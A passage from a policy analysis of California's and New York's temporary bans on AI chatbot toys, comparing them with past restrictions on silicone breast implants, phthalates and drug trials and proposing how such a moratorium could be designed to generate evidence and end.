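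A law could reduce this problem by giving every supplier the same duty, such as asking what each developer is building and refusing to serve a children's product until its maker has shown test results. A dishonest developer could describe a talking toy as an office assistant. Its conversations would soon reveal the lie, but the supplier would have to monitor what small children say to notice. Suppliers would also have great power over small toy makers, which would need some way to appeal.

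Even a strict duty would miss toys that run on freely available models, such as the Meta model in the ToyTalk system, because Meta can't switch off a model once a company has its own copy. Shops and the officials who enforce the law have to check those toys.

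## Whether temporary bans produce evidence and end

California's ban on chatbot toys ends on 1 January 2031 and New York's in February 2032. Supporters say the bans allow time to learn. Senator Padilla's office quoted him as saying his bill "hits the pause button", and Senator Gounardes said New York's pause would let experts study how the toys affect children. American regulators have imposed similar pauses before, and there is a record of how they used the time.

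### Fourteen years of restricted breast implants

Silicone gel breast implants went on sale in the United States in 1962, when the FDA had no power to review them. In the early 1980s, doctors began reporting ruptures and other problems, including cancer and connective tissue disease in some women with implants. The FDA eventually asked manufacturers for evidence, and in 1992 it decided that none had supplied enough, according to the FDA's *Silicone Gel-Filled Breast Implant Timeline*. It then took the implants off the general market.

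Women could still get silicone implants after a mastectomy, to correct a deformity they were born with or to replace an existing implant if they joined a study, but women who only wanted larger breasts could not. The FDA (2011) notes that many chose saline implants instead, although the agency was asking for more data on those too.

The FDA did not clear the trials that led to approval until six and eight years after the restriction, Allergan's in June 1998 and Mentor's in August 2000. In 1999, the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, reviewed the research on implants and found no evidence that they caused cancer or autoimmune disease. The main dangers were local problems such as rupture, infection and tightening scar tissue, which often led to more surgery.

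Some of the best evidence on connective tissue disease didn't depend on the restriction. In 1994, Sherine Gabriel and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic compared 749 women who already had implants with 1,498 who didn't, and found no increase in the disease. They could do this only because many women had received implants while the devices were sold without restriction.

The FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 6 for Allergan's silicone implants in 2003. In 2005 they voted 5 to 4 against Allergan's implants and 7 to 2 for Mentor's. *The History of the FDA & Breast Implants* criticizes the agency for refusing approval in January 2004 for lack of long-term data, then reopening the question with almost the same data. But the FDA's timeline describes Allergan's 2005 application as "updated". In November 2006 the agency approved both companies' implants for reconstruction at any age and for cosmetic surgery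 from age 22. Other silicone implants remained experimental.

The trials had enrolled 715 women for Allergan and 1,008 for Mentor, and at approval they covered only three or four years. The FDA therefore made each company run six more studies. FDA's *Allergan Natrelle* describes the largest, which was to follow more than 40,000 patients for ten years. CancerNetwork reports that Daniel Schultz, who ran the agency's device centre, said it now had "a good understanding of what complications can occur".

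The FDA didn't yet know about a rare lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system that can grow in the scar tissue around an implant. A doctor's report described one case in 1997, but the FDA didn't warn of a possible link until 2011. In July 2019 it asked Allergan to recall its Biocell textured implants, having counted 573 cases and 33 deaths worldwide. Estimates of the risk range from about one in 3,800 women with textured implants to one in 30,000. Even at the higher rate, a trial of 715 women would have an 83% chance of including nobody who ever developed the disease. At that rate, a study of 40,000 would include about ten women who did, but researchers would have to stay in touch with participants to find them. By 2011, Allergan's original trial had ten-year data on only 66% of its patients.

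The lymphoma is linked mainly to an implant's rough surface, not its filling. The FDA had restricted implants by their filling, which was the wrong feature for this particular harm, so saline implants with the same kind of surface stayed on sale throughout.

Supporters of bans can fairly say that manufacturers didn't run the trials during thirty years of open sale but did once the FDA withheld approval. The results were useful to patients, showing that as many as one in five women who had a first cosmetic operation needed an implant removed within ten years. Critics can fairly say that the most frightening claims had little support by 1999, yet the restriction lasted another seven years. The FDA had put the burden of proof on the manufacturers without setting a deadline for starting a trial or deciding what it showed.

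### Phthalates and a ban with an exit

Congress did better with phthalates in toys. In the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, it banned three of them permanently and three provisionally. It also told the Consumer Product Safety Commission to appoint a panel of independent scientists to study the whole group. The Commission then had to decide what to do about the provisional bans.

| Phthalate | Congress in 2008 | The Commission in 2017 |
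|---|---|---|
| DEHP, DBP and BBP | Permanent ban | No change |
| DINP | Provisional ban in child care products and toys that fit in a child's mouth | Made the ban permanent and extended it to all toys |
| DIDP and DnOP | The same provisional ban | Lifted the ban |
| DIBP, DPENP, DHEXP and DCHP | No ban | Banned them |

The law also required the Commission, before lifting a provisional ban, to ensure "a reasonable certainty of no harm" to children, pregnant women and other susceptible people, with a margin of safety. The panel considered the combined effects of phthalates that people absorb from food, cosmetics and other sources. In rats, DINP interfered with male sexual development, as the three permanently banned chemicals did. DIDP and DnOP didn't appear to, and the panel recommended lifting the bans on them.

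The process took far longer than Congress had planned. The panel was supposed to finish about two years after its appointment in 2010, but reported in July 2014. The Commission then had 180 days to issue a rule, but took more than three years. Health and environmental groups sued the Commission in 2016 over the delay, and the settlement set a deadline of October 2017, which the Commission met.

The provisional bans stayed in force until the Commission made its decision, so the delay didn't put the chemicals back in toys. Manufacturers bore the cost, for nine years without good reason in the case of DIDP and DnOP.

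Manufacturers challenged the final rule, and in 2021 a federal appeals court partly agreed. It held that the Commission hadn't given the public a proper chance to comment on its reasoning and hadn't considered the costs of part of the rule. The court sent the rule back to the Commission but left it in force in the meantime.

Chatbot toys would be harder to study this way. The panel could use experiments on rats and measurements of chemicals in people's urine, so no child had to play with a banned toy. Neither method can show whether a talking bear makes a four-year-old less interested in other children.

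### Patients left out of drug trials

Restrictions meant to protect people can also stop researchers from learning about those people. In 1977, with the thalidomide disaster still in mind, the FDA advised companies to exclude women who could become pregnant from the earliest drug trials. The guideline made an exception for life-threatening diseases, but it covered women who used contraception and even women whose husbands had had vasectomies.

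Women could join later trials once a company had animal data on pregnancy and some evidence that the drug worked, but the early trials help determine the dose. In 1992 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, found that for more than 60% of the drugs it examined, women made up a smaller share of trial participants than of patients with the disease. The FDA dropped the restriction the following year.

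The sleeping pill zolpidem shows how long such a gap can last. The FDA approved it in 1992 with the same recommended dose for both sexes. In 2013 it halved the dose for women, because women clear the drug more slowly. Eight hours after a 10-milligram tablet, about 15% of women still had enough in their blood to impair driving, compared with 3% of men. The guideline explains at most part of the delay, since women took part in zolpidem's trials and the FDA could have acted on the difference sooner.

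For children, the lack of testing was sometimes fatal. In the 1950s, hospitals gave the antibiotic chloramphenicol to premature babies to prevent infection. In 1959, Burns, Hodgman and Cass reported a controlled comparison in which about 60% of the babies on the drug died, compared with about 19% of those who got no antibiotic. Newborns couldn't break the drug down fast enough. In the 1960s, the paediatrician Harry Shirkey called children "therapeutic orphans", because drug labels often carried warnings that nobody had tested the product in them. Doctors prescribed the drugs anyway and guessed the dose from a child's weight.

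Congress first offered companies an incentive to do the missing research. Since 1997, a company that carries out the paediatric studies the FDA asks for has been able to get six extra months without generic competition. This gave companies little reason to study old or unprofitable drugs, so a 2002 law arranged public funding for studies of drugs that had lost their patents. The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 then let the FDA require studies of many new drugs in children. The FDA has since added information on children to the labels of more than 1,000 products. Companies ran many of the trials behind the antidepressant warning because of the 1997 incentive, so it helped reveal risks as well as benefits.

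That incentive also had an expiry date, in 2002, and the FDA had to report the results to Congress a year earlier. Congress renewed it twice and made it permanent in 2012. The sunset clause worked roughly as supporters of such clauses hope, though it helped that drug companies wanted the renewal.

Unlike the 1977 guideline, a toy ban keeps children away from the product as well as the research. Therapy chatbots are a closer comparison to the guideline, because their main trials have included only adults while many teenagers already ask general chatbots for advice when they are sad or angry. Those teenagers are in much the same position as Shirkey's patients. Small children will be in that position too if the toy bans end before anyone has studied the toys.

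### Studies missing from the toy laws

New York's bill originally ordered a study, as the successive versions in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A11144B* (2026) show. Four state officials, including the attorney general and the commissioner of mental health, were to report publicly within four years on fourteen topics, including the toys' educational value, whether they replace human company, and whether parents use the controls. Legislators would then have had a year to act before the ban expired.

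The Toy Association's *AI in Toys State and Federal Updates* listed the study as part of the original bill, but lawmakers removed it before passing the bill, and the enacted text provides no money for research. The law doesn't include the task force that the Office of Senator Gounardes still described in June and that the newsletter *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* also mentioned. It therefore imposes the moratorium that the Toy Association opposes without the kind of study the association says it favours.

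California's law doesn't order any research either. Its official digest, as posted on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, lists no appropriation, and the Senate's analysts identified only the costs of extra court cases. Padilla's stated aim was to give safety rules time to catch up. That doesn't strictly require new research, but lawmakers will find it hard to write good rules about attachment without knowing which features cause it.

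| Restriction | Who has to produce evidence | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Silicone implants, 1992 | The manufacturers | The restriction continues |
| Provisional phthalate bans, 2008 | A panel of scientists | The bans continue |
| Chatbot toys in California and New York | Nobody | The bans end |

If the toy bans lapse, the toys would still be subject to both states' other laws on how chatbots may treat minors. But parents would have little more evidence about the toys than they have now.

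California also has less time than the date suggests. Its legislature normally finishes work at the end of August in even-numbered years, so a bill to extend the ban would have to pass by August 2030. Research would need to be ready early that year, about three years after the ban takes effect. New York could restore its study in early 2027, because its governor and legislature often agree on changes to a law after the governor has signed it.

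### Testing a toy that nobody can sell

Even with money, researchers would need toys to test, and neither law has a clear exemption for research. California forbids anyone to manufacture a toy with a companion chatbot, so a university there that built one for an experiment might break the law even if it never sold it. The state's definition of a companion chatbot excludes bots used only for "internal research", but that wording appears in a list of business uses and probably doesn't cover a toy tested with children. New York forbids distributing the toys, which could include lending them to families in a trial.

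Researchers in both states may still study toys that families already own. They would have to find those families before the toys break or the companies shut down the servers. Parents who bought these toys may differ from those who didn't, so such studies would provide weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

Toy companies could run trials in other states, but a good result wouldn't let them return to New York or California any sooner. Researchers elsewhere have more freedom, and lawmakers in the two states could wait for their results. Americans learned about thalidomide in roughly that way, after it had harmed children in other countries.

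Researchers could also learn from the bans themselves by comparing children in New York with children in neighboring New Jersey, much as they compared magnet injuries before and after the rules changed. But few children own these toys. If one child in twenty would have one without the ban, any effect on those children would be twenty times smaller in the statewide average, and researchers would need about 400 times as many children to detect it as they would in a trial. This method works much better for common products or severe injuries than for a small change in how children play.

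### Designing a moratorium to end

A better law would begin with a few questions that researchers can answer before it expires. Legislators would benefit most from knowing whether a companion toy reduces the time children spend playing with others, and whether that effect disappears if the toy has no long-term memory and never claims to be a friend. If the effect does disappear, they could replace the ban with a design rule.

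A trial could give one group of children a companion toy, a second group the same toy without the companion features, and a third an ordinary soft toy. With 400 children in each group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups. A difference of that size would move an average child from the 50th percentile to the 42nd.

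The state should pay independent researchers to run the trial, or charge the cost to companies that want to sell the toys later. The law would exempt approved studies from the ban on making and distributing the toys. Federal rules on research with children would be an obstacle. If a study offers children no direct benefit, ethics boards can usually approve it only if the risk is minimal or slightly above minimal. Approval is harder to get when the legislature has just called the toys dangerous. Researchers could start with older children and short sessions with a parent present, and extend the trial to younger children and longer use only if the early results were reassuring. The FDA's TEMPO pilot uses supervision for a similar purpose with patients.

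New York could still fit this into its five years:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Lawmakers add funding, a research exemption and the conditions for ending the ban |
| Summer 2027 | Researchers survey families, including those who bought toys for Christmas 2026 |
| 2028 to 2030 | Supervised trials |
| February 2031 | Public report |
| September 2031 | Decision on each type of toy and age group |
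| February 2032 | The ban ends for toys that met the conditions |

Lawmakers should set the conditions before they see any results. For example, a type of toy could return for children aged six to twelve if the trial ruled out a drop of more than a fifth of a standard deviation in play with others. A harmless toy would have about an 80% chance of meeting that condition with 400 children in each group, and about 90% with 525. As with phthalates, some types could return while others stayed banned. Each product would still need tests of what it says, because a trial of one well-made bear is little evidence of how well the filters in a competitor's toy work.

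The conditions also have to be achievable. In 1976 California banned new nuclear power plants until the federal government had approved a way to permanently dispose of their most dangerous waste. Nearly fifty years later, the country still had no permanent site for it. A toy ban that ended only when experts agreed that AI companions were safe could last just as long. If the trials are inconclusive, the law could allow one two-year extension, with money for a larger trial, and then move the toys to case-by-case approval.

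### Lobbying before the deadline

A drawback of a fixed decision date is that companies know exactly when to lobby. They can prepare products in advance and press officials to accept whatever evidence exists by then. Carpenter found that drugs approved just before FDA deadlines had more safety problems, which suggests that deadline pressure can affect decisions even at an expert agency. A legislature facing a well-funded industry may do worse. A trial that needs another six months may also look like a failure.

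The implant case shows the opposite danger. The FDA had no end date for its restriction, and women waited years before the decisive trials began. Companies can also lobby when there is no deadline, as Common Sense Media says they did before Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064. Publishing the report several months before the decision would at least give parents and outside researchers time to check a company's claims.

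What happens when lawmakers miss the date probably matters more than the date itself. The phthalate rule was years late, but nobody could gain the right to sell the banned toys by delaying it. Under the current laws in California and New York, a company that wants to sell chatbot toys again only has to keep a bill to extend the ban from passing. It doesn't have to win a vote or show that the toys are safe.
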